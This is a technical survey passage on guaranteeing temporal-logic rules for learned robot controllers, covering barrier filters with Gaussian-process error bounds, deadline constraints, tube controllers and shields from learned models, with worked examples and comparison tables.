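Vector closure certificates were faster than single ones wherever both existed. But in three of the four systems, functions of one state were faster still, so functions of pairs of states are worth the extra time mainly when simpler certificates fail. The weights also have to be fixed before the search, and Oumer and colleagues leave a better way of choosing them to future work.

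Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, use a series of functions that each cover a different number of steps. The first covers single steps, the second covers two steps, and so on, up to a last function that covers every longer stretch. Only the last function has to decrease between visits. It need not cover visits that are close together, because any infinite series of visits contains infinitely many that are far enough apart for the proof.

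For a predator-prey model with three variables, three functions of degree 4 proved in 133 seconds that the populations visit a region only finitely often. A search for a single closure certificate up to degree 5 took 492 seconds and found none. In a model of two cooled rooms, the temperatures had to stay in one region until they reached a second region and remained there for ever. Three degree-3 functions per pair of automaton states proved this in 33 seconds, while a search for a single function up to degree 6 failed after 52 seconds.

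### Why a certificate is not yet a filter

The co-Büchi, closure, vector and interpolation-inspired certificates all verify fixed systems in discrete time. In the model of the two heated rooms, for instance, f includes the formula that sets the heating from the room's temperature, so the proof would no longer apply if a learner changed the heating. A filter instead needs a condition on inputs, and every state in its set must have an input that meets it.

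Murali and colleagues cite papers from 2024 that use co-Büchi certificates to synthesise controllers for large networks of systems, for stochastic systems, and from data. They also explain why synthesis is hard for general omega-regular properties. A controller cannot rely on an automaton whose choices depend on the future, and the deterministic alternatives also require some regions to be visited infinitely often, which would take an unbounded counter to track. They suggest good-for-games automata, which are nondeterministic but still usable for control, as a possible solution. The papers that introduced closure certificates and the interpolation-inspired version leave controller synthesis to future work.

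R5 alone is an easier case. Oumer and colleagues describe an earlier kind of ranking function, introduced by Chatterjee and colleagues, for systems that must keep returning to a target. The function is never negative along a run and falls by at least η at every step outside the target. If its value is 12 and η is 0.5, the system reaches the target within 24 steps.

A filter could require such a fall at every step, but the robot would then have to head back as soon as it left A. The filter could instead compare the number of steps needed to return with the number left for the trip, and intervene only when they are equal. For the robot with a top speed of 1, this again gives the disc of radius 35 − s. If the model of the robot's motion is correct, the filter guarantees R5 while leaving the learner free for most of the trip.

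## Timed barrier filters when the dynamics are learned

A filter has to predict how long the trip back to A will take so that the robot leaves in time. The methods so far assumed an exact model, or a disturbance whose effect the controller could bound or overpower. A real robot may have worn motors or drive on sand, so it may move differently than the model predicts, and engineers often have to estimate the difference from data. A barrier filter can use such an estimate if it comes with an error bound.

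### The error bound as a margin

Suppose the robot moves according to x' = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x), where the designer knows f and g but not w. The usual way to learn w is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at any point from measurements at other points. It gives a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the measurements. Multiplying the standard deviation by a suitable factor gives an error bound Δ(x). Each component of w(x) differs from the matching component of m(x) by at most the matching component of Δ(x).

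The filter enforces the barrier condition for the worst w within that bound:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + m(x)) − |∇h(x)|·Δ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here |∇h(x)| is the gradient with each component replaced by its absolute value. The new terms do not contain u, so a quadratic program can still find the nearest acceptable input.

In the earlier example of a wall at x₁ = 20, the robot could approach at up to 1 unit per second when it was 2 units away. If the model predicts a drift of 0.2 towards the wall, with an error of at most 0.1, the largest acceptable command towards the wall falls to 0.7 at that distance. At the wall itself, the robot must command at least 0.3 away from it. The filter can still protect the whole workspace if the robot can always command that much.

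*Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) applies this margin to a simulated pendulum with unknown friction and restoring forces. The pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target that swung almost to that limit. Before any learning, the error bound on the unknown acceleration was about 1,005 radians per second squared, although the true value for a pendulum at rest at the limit is about 50. A filter that kept the initial bound was safe but stopped the pendulum from following the target near the limit. With a bound that shrank as data came in, the pendulum followed the target throughout.

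The same pattern appeared with a simulated wheeled robot on a slope. With the initial bound, the filter intervened constantly and the robot did not reach its goals. The robot reached them only when both the filter and the controller that proposed the commands used the updated model.

For their error bound, Gutierrez and Hoagg assume that a certain norm of w, which measures how large and irregular the function is, stays below a number the designer supplies. Measurements at finitely many points cannot confirm this, because w could have a narrow spike between them. Their theorem also places no limit on the input.

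### What an error costs when there is a deadline

The data-driven filters that Wabersich and colleagues survey enforce static constraints on the state. Model error is a bigger problem for deadlines. Under R3, the robot has 15 seconds to cover the 5 units to the edge of A, so it must average at least 1/3 unit per second. Suppose its model is x' = u + w, its top speed is 0.5, and the size of w never exceeds w̄. If the robot drives straight at A at top speed, it will approach at 0.5 − w̄ or faster.

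| Error bound w̄ | Guaranteed speed towards A | Time needed to guarantee arrival | Latest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 s | 5 s |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 12.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 15 s | immediately |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 16.7 s | too late from the start |

With an error bound of 0.2, no filter can guarantee R3 from the origin. The robot may still arrive on time, since it needs only 10 seconds if the actual error is zero. The same bound would do little harm to R1, because a robot that can command 0.5 can always hold its position against a push of 0.2. A filter can guarantee R1 for any error up to the robot's top speed, but it can guarantee R3 only for errors up to the difference between the top speed and the speed needed to meet the deadline.

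The sequential barriers in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* include this calculation. For a single stationary target, the barrier is

b = time left − distance to the target / (top speed − w̄)

The error bound also has to appear in the filter's condition, because the disturbance affects how fast b changes. The inequality in Yüksel and colleagues' quadratic program contains the commanded velocity but no term for the disturbance. If w̄ = 0.1, the program allows a command of 0.4 towards A when b reaches zero. If the disturbance then pushes the robot back at 0.1, it approaches at only 0.3 and b becomes negative. The condition requires more speed as b falls, but with α(b) = 0.5b the robot can still be up to half a second late, even if the program uses no slack. Subtracting w̄/(0.5 − w̄) from the left side of the inequality fixes this, because the filter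 then requires full speed when b is zero.

Delays add up when the robot has several places to visit. The trip to A and then to station D covers up to 25 units. At a top speed of 0.5, the robot needs to allow 50 seconds with a perfect model, 62.5 seconds with an error bound of 0.1, and 83.3 seconds with a bound of 0.2. A target that can move away at 0.1 has the same effect on a single trip as another 0.1 of model error.

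For R4, the bound on model error limits how far the robot can explore. If it drives straight out from A at 0.5 units per second and must be sure of returning within 90 seconds of its last visit, it can go 22.5 units with a perfect model. An error bound of 0.2 reduces this to about 17 units, even if the actual error is zero.

Model error also undermines the thin-tube argument that a barrier exists for every bounded formula, because copying the inputs of a known trajectory no longer keeps the robot close to it. If nearby states can move apart at a rate equal to the distance between them, a model error of one millionth of a unit per second can grow to about 3 units over 15 seconds. To stay in the tube, the robot has to steer back towards the centre, which uses input it might also need to meet the deadline.

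### Driving where there is no data

A Gaussian process predicts the dynamics best in places the robot has already been. The robot can obey R1 by staying near those places, but R3 requires it to reach A, perhaps across ground where it has no measurements. To guarantee arrival, the filter needs an error bound for every part of the route before the robot has to leave.

The bound does not have to be equally tight everywhere. If it is 0.1 for the first 3 units of the route and 0.2 for the last 2, the robot needs 3/0.4 + 2/0.3, or about 14.2 seconds, which is soon enough. If the bound for the last 2 units is 0.3, the total rises to 17.5 seconds, which is too late. The designer then has to collect data near A before imposing the deadline, or find a route through areas with more data, which can have a shorter guaranteed travel time even if it is longer.

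### Changing the model in mid-task

A robot can also collect data while it carries out its task. Gutierrez and Hoagg use a model that holds 100 measurements. To keep the model from growing, they replace an old measurement with the newest one every millisecond, keeping half of the data for the robot's present surroundings and half for other places. The calculation is fast because it updates the previous result instead of starting again.

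A sudden change of model would make the filter's commands jump, so the method blends the old prediction and error bound smoothly into the new ones. If the old and new error bounds are both correct, so is the blended bound.

New data can make it possible to guarantee a task. Suppose the robot starts with an error bound of 0.2, so the filter cannot guarantee R3. If measurements in the first second reduce the bound to 0.1 along the whole route, the robot needs 12.5 seconds and has 14 left, so the filter can guarantee R3 from then on.

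An upward revision can do the opposite. With a bound of 0.1, the filter may let the learner stay at the origin for 2.5 seconds, since the trip takes at most 12.5 seconds. If new data then raise the bound to 0.15, the trip needs about 14.3 seconds. The robot could have guaranteed arriving on time by leaving immediately, but it has already used up the spare time. With a deadline, a looser bound can therefore mean that the robot should have left earlier, whereas with a fixed set it calls for a stronger input from now on.

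A bound may rise because the original assumption was wrong, because the ground has changed, or because the model has discarded useful data. Only the last case is easy to fix. As long as w does not change, a correct old bound remains correct, so the filter can keep the smaller of the old and new bounds at each state. For the other cases, the designer can reserve some time, which makes the filter less permissive.

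*Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) studies a robot with known dynamics and unknown obstacle positions. The robot builds a new barrier from each scan of its surroundings. Each barrier is valid for a fixed time and includes extra distance for how far the obstacles could move in that time. For example, if obstacles move at up to 0.5 units per second and a scan stays in use for 0.4 seconds, the barrier adds 0.2 units to the required distance.

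The filter enforces a weighted average of the current barriers, with weights that rise and fall smoothly as scans arrive and expire. If the average is non-negative, at least one barrier is non-negative, which is enough to guarantee the distance. This holds only if every barrier in the average is correct, so averaging would not fix a deadline barrier built on a wrong error bound. Zarabini and colleagues also assume that the quadratic program always has a solution, but a new scan that reveals a nearby obstacle could make it infeasible.

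### A probability for the whole task

Many error bounds for learned models hold only with a stated probability, but guaranteeing a deadline requires them to hold until the robot arrives. With an update every millisecond, R3 involves 15,000 models. If each model's bound has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, these chances add up to more than 1, which guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure by this method that all the bounds are correct, each bound can have at most about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of being wrong. More certainty from the same data requires wider bounds, which lengthen the guaranteed travel time.

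Rules without an end date are harder still. For R4 or R5, the chances of failure over infinitely many updates must add up to a small number, so each later bound must be more certain than the last. A single bound that covers all states and all updates at once can avoid this. Gutierrez and Hoagg's bound does so, and it always holds if their assumptions about w and the measurement noise are true. The designer then has to judge how likely those assumptions are to be true.

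*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, by Bahari Kordabad, Charitidou and colleagues, uses time-varying barriers to compute a lower bound on the probability that a system with random motion satisfies an entire STL specification with a chosen robustness. But random motion is a different problem from an unknown model. Noise that changes from moment to moment partly averages out over a trip, whereas if the model overestimates the robot's speed, the robot can move more slowly than predicted all the way to A.

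### Which part of the formula is enforced during learning

Several methods combine barriers, temporal logic and reinforcement learning, but most enforce only part of the formula while the robot learns. They reward the robot for satisfying the rest.

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, translate a formula into an automaton with trap states, from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formula. The barriers change with the automaton's state and block moves into a trap. For "stay out of B until you reach A", the barriers would keep the robot out of B until it had reached A, so the method enforces the order of visits. It rewards reaching A but does not enforce it. The quadratic program also has a term that pulls the robot towards its next goal, but the program can relax this term. The language has no time windows, so it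 cannot express R3.

In the simulation, a robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while staying in a channel. The barriers kept it in the channel throughout training. The robot's own dynamics were known, but two moving obstacles were not. Only the reward discouraged the robot from hitting them, so it could still do so while learning. Without the learner, the robot headed for the nearest goal, which lay outside the channel, and the barriers sometimes left it stuck at the edge. After training, it turned round and went to the other goal.

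*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) comes closer to the problem of unknown dynamics. Cai and Vasile model the dynamics as a known part plus an unknown term, and they learn the unknown term with a Gaussian process under the same kind of assumption that Gutierrez and Hoagg make. The task is "always stay in the safe set, and satisfy the goal", where the goal can be almost any LTL formula. Barriers enforce the safety requirement during training with high probability. An automaton tracks which parts of the goal remain and provides a reward for progress through them.

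R5 can be expressed in this language, but the method does not guarantee that the robot will return to A during training. R2 would also be part of the goal, because the safe set does not depend on the robot's past. The method therefore guarantees R1 under uncertainty and aims to maximize the probability of satisfying everything else once learning has finished.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Chen, Zou and Li (2023) turn the STL formula's robustness into a reference curve for the reward and use robust barriers for safety. Yüksel and colleagues point out that this method enforces only safety constraints during learning and does not cover the full STL syntax. In *Data-Driven Safe Policy Optimization for Black-Box Dynamical Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) do not assume known dynamics. They learn a barrier for safety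 alongside a controller meant to complete an LTL task.

| Method | Enforced during learning | Left to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Belta | staying in a channel, and avoiding moves that make the formula impossible | reaching the goals, avoiding moving obstacles |
| Cai and Vasile | staying in a safe set, with high probability | the LTL goal |
| Chen, Zou and Li | safety constraints | the STL task |
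| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | safety, through a learned barrier | the LTL task |
| Yüksel and colleagues | the whole timed formula, apart from short delays | a separate objective, such as monitoring a region |

Only Yüksel and colleagues enforce deadlines during learning, and they have the designer supply the error bound instead of learning it. A Gaussian process could provide the bound, but the filter would need a bound that holds for the entire route and a way to handle revisions to it.

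*Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* instead uses neural networks to learn the dynamics and the controller together. The controller is a recurrent network, so it can retain information about earlier parts of a run, as STL formulas often require. The method applies barrier functions to the learned model to improve safety, which is a weaker aim than guaranteeing a deadline.

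### Staying in a tube without a model

The box-shaped tubes of Das and colleagues avoid learning altogether. Their controller uses only the robot's state and the edges of the tube. For one state variable x in a tube from L(t) to U(t), it first computes the robot's relative position:

e = (2x − L − U) / (U − L)

This is 0 in the middle of the tube, −1 at the lower edge and 1 at the upper edge. The input is then

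u = −k · 4 / ((U − L)(1 − e²)) · ln((1 + e)/(1 − e))

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The logarithm and the fraction before it both grow without limit as the robot nears an edge. For a tube of width 2 and k = 1, the input grows as follows.

| Share of the way from the middle to the edge | Size of the input |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 31 |
| 99% | 532 |
| 99.9% | 7,604 |

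Because of this growth, the controller doesn't need a model of the dynamics. The unknown forces and the speed of the tube's edges are both bounded inside the tube, so the input becomes strong enough to overcome them before the robot reaches an edge. For example, if x' = u + w and a constant disturbance of 31 pushes the robot outward in a stationary tube, the robot comes to rest 90% of the way to the edge. With a smaller k, it comes to rest closer to the edge but still inside the tube.

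The input therefore stays finite in any one run, but nobody can say in advance how large it will get without knowing the forces. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the control effort "remains unbounded". The proof also assumes that the input changes continuously. A computer that updates it every hundredth of a second could hold an input of 532 long enough to move the robot more than 5 units, all the way across a tube of width 2.

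The method needs some knowledge of how the inputs act. The system must have as many inputs as state variables, and the symmetric part of g(x) must be positive definite, or negative definite with the sign of k reversed. In the positive case, the velocity an input produces always points within 90 degrees of the input, so a push towards the middle never moves the state outward. The strength of this effect can be unknown as long as it never fades to zero. A car does not qualify because no input moves it sideways.

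Das and colleagues tested the controller on two simulated systems. An omnidirectional robot had to shuttle between two regions, taking 3 to 4 time units for each trip, then stay in a third region, while avoiding two obstacles. Computing its tube took about a minute. A rotating spacecraft had to reach one of two target regions between 7 and 8 seconds and another between 14 and 15 seconds, while avoiding an unsafe region. Computing its tube took 0.91 seconds, and computing the controls took about 0.04 seconds more. Mixed-integer programming took 7,938 seconds for the same task.

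The sampling check on the spacecraft's tube passed with a margin of only 0.01. The task also includes a choice between two targets, and with such a choice the check can miss trajectories that drift across the tube.

This controller replaces a learner's commands, whereas a filter corrects them. It steers towards the middle of the tube at all times.

### Repeating tasks without a model

Bayezeed, Das and Jagtap (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Tubes Based Controller Synthesis Against Omega-Regular Specifications for Unknown Systems*, extend tube control to rules like R5. They start from a Büchi automaton and choose one accepting run, an opening stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever. They divide the run into overlapping groups of three consecutive states. Each group becomes a reach-avoid task that starts where the label allows the first transition and ends where the label allows the second.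 In between, the robot may pass only through places where the automaton can remain in the middle state. The controller builds a tube for each task and switches to the next tube when the robot reaches the current target.

The automaton's nondeterminism is not a problem here, because the designer chooses the whole run beforehand and every label depends on the robot's position. This approach would not work for a rule about alarms, since the controller cannot decide when an alarm will sound.

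Their controller also covers systems in which the input acts through several stages. For example, a motor's torque changes a joint's speed, which changes the joint's angle. The tube law first computes the speed that would keep the angle in its tube. A second law of the same form then computes the torque that keeps the actual speed close to the computed speed. Each stage has its own unknown dynamics and must meet the condition on how inputs act.

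In one simulated test, a two-joint robot arm had to visit two targets infinitely often while avoiding an obstacle. In another, a mobile robot had to keep collecting objects from two places, going to a delivery point after each pickup before visiting the other pickup place. The second task combines two rules like R5 with ordering rules like R2.

The proof has a gap at the switch from one task to the next. The controller switches as soon as the robot reaches the edge of its target. The next tube starts inside the target but may be too narrow to contain that point, and the control law works only if the robot starts inside the tube. The designer could close this gap by letting the robot follow the old tube until that tube lies fully inside the target, and by making the new tube wider at its start.

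Like Das and colleagues, Bayezeed and colleagues leave input limits to future work. Adding them would make an error bound necessary again. If the robot's top speed is 0.5 and an unknown current pushes it away from A at 0.6, no controller can get it there. A tube for R3 whose edge closes in on A at 1/3 unit per second works for this robot only if 1/3 + w̄ is at most 0.5, and the tube controller cannot determine whether it is.

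## Shields from learned models, and the specifications barriers do not yet match

A tube controller can require more input than the robot can produce. A shield built from data avoids this by choosing from a list of actions that the robot can carry out. It learns the effect of each action from experiments. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, built such a shield for continuous systems with unknown dynamics. It can enforce rules with memory and deadlines, but it works in discrete steps and divides the state space into cells.

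### From samples to ranges of probability

The system moves according to x(k+1) = f(x(k), a) + v(k), where a is one of finitely many actions, f is unknown and v is bounded random noise. The bound matters because unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, would eventually push a robot out of any bounded workspace, whatever the controller did. Each data point consists of a state, an action and the next state.

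Reed and Lahijanian first learn f by deep kernel learning, which is Gaussian process regression with inputs that first pass through a neural network. The network learns which states to treat as similar. The model's error bound fails with probability at most δ and, as in Gutierrez and Hoagg's method, relies on an assumed limit on how large and irregular f is.

They then divide the state space into cells and work out where each action could take the robot from each cell. Each transition gets a range of probabilities, because the robot could start anywhere in the cell. Suppose a cell runs from 0 to 0.1 and an action moves the robot 0.12 to the right. The robot lands between 0.12 and 0.22, which is either in the next cell or the one after. Its starting position determines which, so the probability of each ranges from 0 to 1. Noise and model error can put other cells within reach. The result is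 an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transition probabilities are ranges.

Next, the method pairs each cell with the state of an automaton that detects violations, which gives product states like those of an ordinary shield. For each product state, an algorithm computes the highest probability of a violation under any choice of the remaining actions and any probabilities within the ranges. It removes actions whose violation probability reaches a chosen limit, which is 5% in the experiments, and repeats the computation with the actions that are left. If every action in a state reaches the limit, the algorithm keeps the least risky one but doesn't count the state as safe. From a safe state, the learner can choose freely among the remaining actions, and the probability of a violation stays below the limit.

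### Sharing out a small risk

When a rule tolerates some risk, there may be no single most permissive shield, although Reed and Lahijanian call the remaining set of policies maximal. Suppose action a carries a 4% risk and otherwise leads to a second cell, where action b carries a 3% risk and action c carries none. Actions a and b are each acceptable alone, but a followed by b has a risk of about 6.9%, which is too high. The algorithm removes a and keeps b, which also rules out a followed by c, even though that sequence has a risk of only 4%.

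Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding a risk budget to the shield's memory. A robot that starts with a 5% budget and takes action a has about 1% left in the second cell. It can then take c, or take b with probability about one third. If it reached the second cell without taking any risk, it still has its 5% and can take b freely. They prove that, on a finite model with ranges of probability, this shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one.

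They obtain the ranges by counting how often each action leads to each state in a simulator. With few samples the ranges are wide, and for one version of the game Pacman they were too wide to build a shield. Shields that used the estimated probabilities without ranges often failed to reach the required level of safety when data were limited. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise treats safety with a learned model as provable only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

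### The wet robot

Reed and Lahijanian's most complex rule for a two-dimensional system concerns a robot that travels between a reward zone and a charging station. The reward zone is in a wet area, and the robot must not charge while wet. It dries by visiting a drying area or after three time steps. It must also avoid obstacles.

The automaton for this rule needs only five states. One represents a dry robot, three represent a wet robot with one, two or three steps of drying left, and the fifth is the bad state. Each step in the wet area resets the timer to three. In a cell next to the charging station, the shield can therefore block a move while the timer is running and allow the same move once it runs out.

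The data consisted of 1,000 samples for each action. Building the finite model took about 16 minutes, and removing the unsafe actions took less than a second. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated a million random starts for 1,000 steps each and found no violations. The true violation rate for such runs is therefore probably below about 3 in a million, far below the shield's 5% limit. The robot could also keep travelling between the reward zone and the charger, although the shield did not force it to.

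The rule combines memory, a time limit and a condition that can recur. A barrier on position alone would have to keep the robot away from the charger permanently. The language of Yüksel and colleagues excludes both this rule and the follow-up rule.

The formulas that Reed and Lahijanian define have no open-ended "until", so they cannot express R2 directly. But their algorithm needs only an automaton, and R2 has one. The formulas can express R3, because a deadline is a choice among finitely many future steps.

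### Two steps ahead for a satellite

The second system was an Earth-observing satellite in a realistic simulator. Every minute, its controller chose among 35 modes, such as pointing at the sun, sending data to the ground or photographing a target. The model's six variables were the battery's charge, the speed of the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, the satellite's three rates of rotation and its pointing error relative to the sun. The satellite was unsafe if its charge fell below 20% or its wheels spun too fast.

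Reed and Lahijanian collected 125,000 samples for each mode, which adds up to more than eight years of simulated flight. They divided the state space into 51,450 cells. Building the finite model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

This shield enforced the rule "remain safe for the next two steps". It could guarantee the rule from 59.6% of the cells, while in 20.4% no action was good enough. In a simulation of 1,000 satellites over 10 orbits, with modes chosen at random, all 1,000 survived with the shield, whereas every satellite failed early without it, usually because it ran out of power.

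The two-step guarantee alone does not explain this result. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or 900 decisions, and a 5% risk at each decision would permit many failures. A satellite could also be safe for two steps and certain to fail on the third. When Reed and Lahijanian asked for a shield to keep the satellite safe for all time, the algorithm could not certify any action.

### Why uncertainty erodes long horizons

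If the model cannot rule out a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, the total risk passes 5% after 51 steps, and failure is certain over an infinite run. A guarantee for all time therefore needs a region where the possible risk per step is zero or falls quickly enough to keep the total small.

Data alone rarely show that a risk is zero. Suppose an action never led to a crash in 1,000 trials. At 95% confidence for a single transition, the statistical method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still allows a crash probability of about 0.37%. That uses up a 5% risk budget after 13 steps. To rule out the crash, they assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

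Errors in the predicted motion also add up. Suppose noise and model error together could push a robot outward by 0.06 units per step, and its strongest action pushes it inward by 0.04. In the worst case, the robot drifts outward by 0.02 units per step, so it is safe for about 50 steps if it starts 1 unit from the edge, but no position is safe forever. Reducing the model error or strengthening the action by just over 0.02 units per step would let the robot hold its position indefinitely.

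The grid makes this worse. If the cells are 0.1 wide, a drift of 0.02 can carry a robot across a cell boundary, and the model then treats every position in the new cell as possible. The worst-case drift becomes a whole cell per step, so the robot 1 unit from the edge is safe for only about 10 steps.

Reed and Lahijanian attribute the satellite result mainly to the choice of variables. The model includes how fast the reaction wheels spin but not in which direction, so it has to allow for a manoeuvre either slowing them down or speeding them up. More variables would help but would require many more cells.

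Their ranges also allow for the learned model's error bound failing with probability δ at every step. Over an infinite run, this would add up to certain failure. A single bound for all states at once, like Gutierrez and Hoagg's, would avoid this.

### A barrier certificate that removes inputs

Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates*, use a similar procedure to keep a system in a set. They too learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process and divide the state space into cells. The system's inputs are continuous, so they divide their range into intervals, and the filter allows or forbids each interval as a whole.

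Their barrier assigns each cell a number that represents risk, with a value of 1 outside the safe set. If the barrier is at most η at the start and its expected value rises by at most β per step, then the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least

1 − (η + βN)

The method finds the pair of cell and input interval that raises the barrier most, removes that pair and computes a new barrier, repeating until the bound reaches the target. In the experiments the target was 99.99% over 100 steps, so β could be at most one in a million. A guarantee for 200 steps would halve that limit, and a guarantee for all time would require β to be zero.

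The experiments tested the method on a linear system and a simplified car that could move in any direction. The table shows how much of the input range remained available.

| System | Dynamics | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | learned from 500 samples | 88.8% |
| Linear | learned from 2,000 samples | 91.2% |
| Linear | known | 93.6% |
| Simplified car | learned from 500 samples | 39.5% |
| Simplified car | learned from 1,000 samples | 40.1% |
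| Simplified car | learned from 1,500 samples | 49.5% |

More data therefore made the filter more permissive. In 1,000 simulated runs with random permitted inputs, neither system left its safe set. The computation took less than two minutes for the linear system and 1 to 1.5 hours for the car.

This certificate closely resembles a shield whose automaton has a single safe state. It needs a grid, so it loses one advantage of barriers, but it handles continuous, limited inputs. Mazouz and colleagues leave temporal logic to future work.

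Other data-driven barrier methods also concentrate on keeping the state in a set. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2020) designs controllers with a probabilistic safety guarantee. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) adds input limits and accounts for how the state changes between updates. The input must be strong enough to overcome both that change and the model's error, so a more accurate model generally reduces the input strength needed. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses learned sets as a shield that can be updated during training, if the designer supplies an initial safe set.

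### Relying on a backup or on experience

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) apply model predictive shielding to learned dynamics, so they do not compute a shield for the whole state space. The designer supplies a backup controller and a safe set. The filter allows an action only if the predicted states, including their uncertainty, stay within the limits and end in the safe set.

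The risks of individual decisions add up, so a risk of 0.01% per decision gives a guarantee of 90% over 1,000 steps. For an infinite run, Goodall and Belardinelli reduce the permitted risk over time. With one of their schedules and a total risk of at most 5%, the filter could accept a risk of only about 5 in a billion at the 1,000th step.

The real risk per decision can exceed the stated risk, because the filter sizes its uncertainty ellipsoid with a formula that is correct for one flat boundary at one moment. A robot usually has to respect several limits over many predicted steps, and the risks add up. In 11 dimensions, an ellipsoid sized for 99.99% by this formula contains only about 76% of a Gaussian distribution.

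In experiments on ten tasks, the filter prevented all violations by the end of training, but some occurred early, before the learned model was accurate. On the hardest task, a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the filter intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small set of states that the backup could protect.

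The dynamic shields of Waga and colleagues need no backup and no initial model. As the learner explores, an algorithm records the sequences of actions and outcomes as a tree, then merges branches that behave alike to form a small automaton. The method regularly computes a new shield from this automaton. Because of the merging, the shield can block an action that the learner has never tried in a given situation if the same action led to a violation in a similar one.

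The shield treats actions it has no data on as safe, since blocking them would stop the learner from exploring, so the shield is learned partly from violations. In a car-racing game, the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell by about 77% compared with unshielded learning. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned automaton includes everything the real system can do, which requires enough exploration.

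Unlike the backup filter, a dynamic shield can enforce rules with memory, such as a minimum time between valve changes. It can also account for outside events, because the automaton includes the environment's actions. However, the shield must be able to observe these actions, and the system must behave deterministically once both sides have acted.

### What exists for each class of rule

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use data to verify or control systems. Some of these methods build finite models that support specifications beyond safety. For example, a method by Hashimoto and colleagues learns a partly unknown system with Gaussian processes and can design a controller for arbitrary specifications. Samari and colleagues describe barrier-like certificates as potentially easier to scale, but often harder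 to construct for rich specifications.

They also describe a certificate method by Ajeleye and Zamani that uses data to design a controller that limits how many times the system visits a given region. For control that responds to outside events, *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper, *Context-triggered games for reactive synthesis over stochastic systems via control barrier certificates*.

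The strength of such guarantees depends on how researchers collect the data. With independent random samples, a method can usually show only that its model is right for most of the state space. This is a weak basis for a filter because a learner may spend much of its time where the model is wrong. Sampling on a regular grid can extend the guarantee to every state if there is a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary. But with ten points per variable, a six-variable system needs a million samples for each action. Knowing the form of the dynamics, such as polynomials with certain terms, can reduce this to data from one or two runs.

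The table compares barriers and learned shields by class of rule. "No method was found" does not mean that none exists.

| Rule | Barriers, known dynamics | Barriers, learned dynamics and limited inputs | Shields from learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in a set (R1) | Ames and colleagues; backup filters for limited inputs | Mazouz and colleagues, for a fixed number of steps; *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control*, if inputs are strong enough | Reed and Lahijanian, with a finite list of actions; Goodall and Belardinelli, with a given backup and safe set |
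| Deadline (R3) | Lindemann and Dimarogonas, with unlimited inputs; Buyukkocak and colleagues, with limited speed | No method was found. Yüksel and colleagues use a given error bound and allow short delays | Reed and Lahijanian, for deadlines in steps; covered by the proof but not tested on a task like R3 |
| Order with memory (R2) | Li and Belta, with barriers that change with an automaton | No method was found. Cai and Vasile reward the right order but do not enforce it | Reed and Lahijanian, through the automaton; Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, with a finite abstraction |
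| Nested timed response | Das and colleagues, with unlimited inputs and a tube chosen in advance | No method was found | Reed and Lahijanian, tested on the wet robot |
| Reaction to uncontrolled events | Gundana and Kress-Gazit, for robots that can move in every direction | No method was found | Waga and colleagues, once the learned automaton covers the real system |
| Endless repetition (R5) | A new barrier for each trip; most certificates only verify a fixed controller | No method was found for R5 itself. Ajeleye and Zamani limit visits to a region | No method was found for continuous systems. Anand and colleagues need the complete finite graph |

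Yüksel and colleagues also cite three methods that enforce time-limited rules with a stated probability during learning, but these work only in discrete state spaces.

### Where the barrier constructions break down

The difficult step in enforcing a deadline is getting a good enough error bound for the whole route before the robot sets off. Most learned filters only protect a fixed set, and they can tighten their error bounds as the robot gathers data.

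Rules that require memory of the order of visits can fail when the filter switches barriers. Under R2, the switch is harmless because reaching A only removes the barrier around B. But a rule that adds a restriction after a visit, as the wet-robot rule does, causes the hand-over problem described earlier. With learned dynamics, the designer must prove that the robot can obey the new restriction from every state where the switch could happen and under every model within the error bound.

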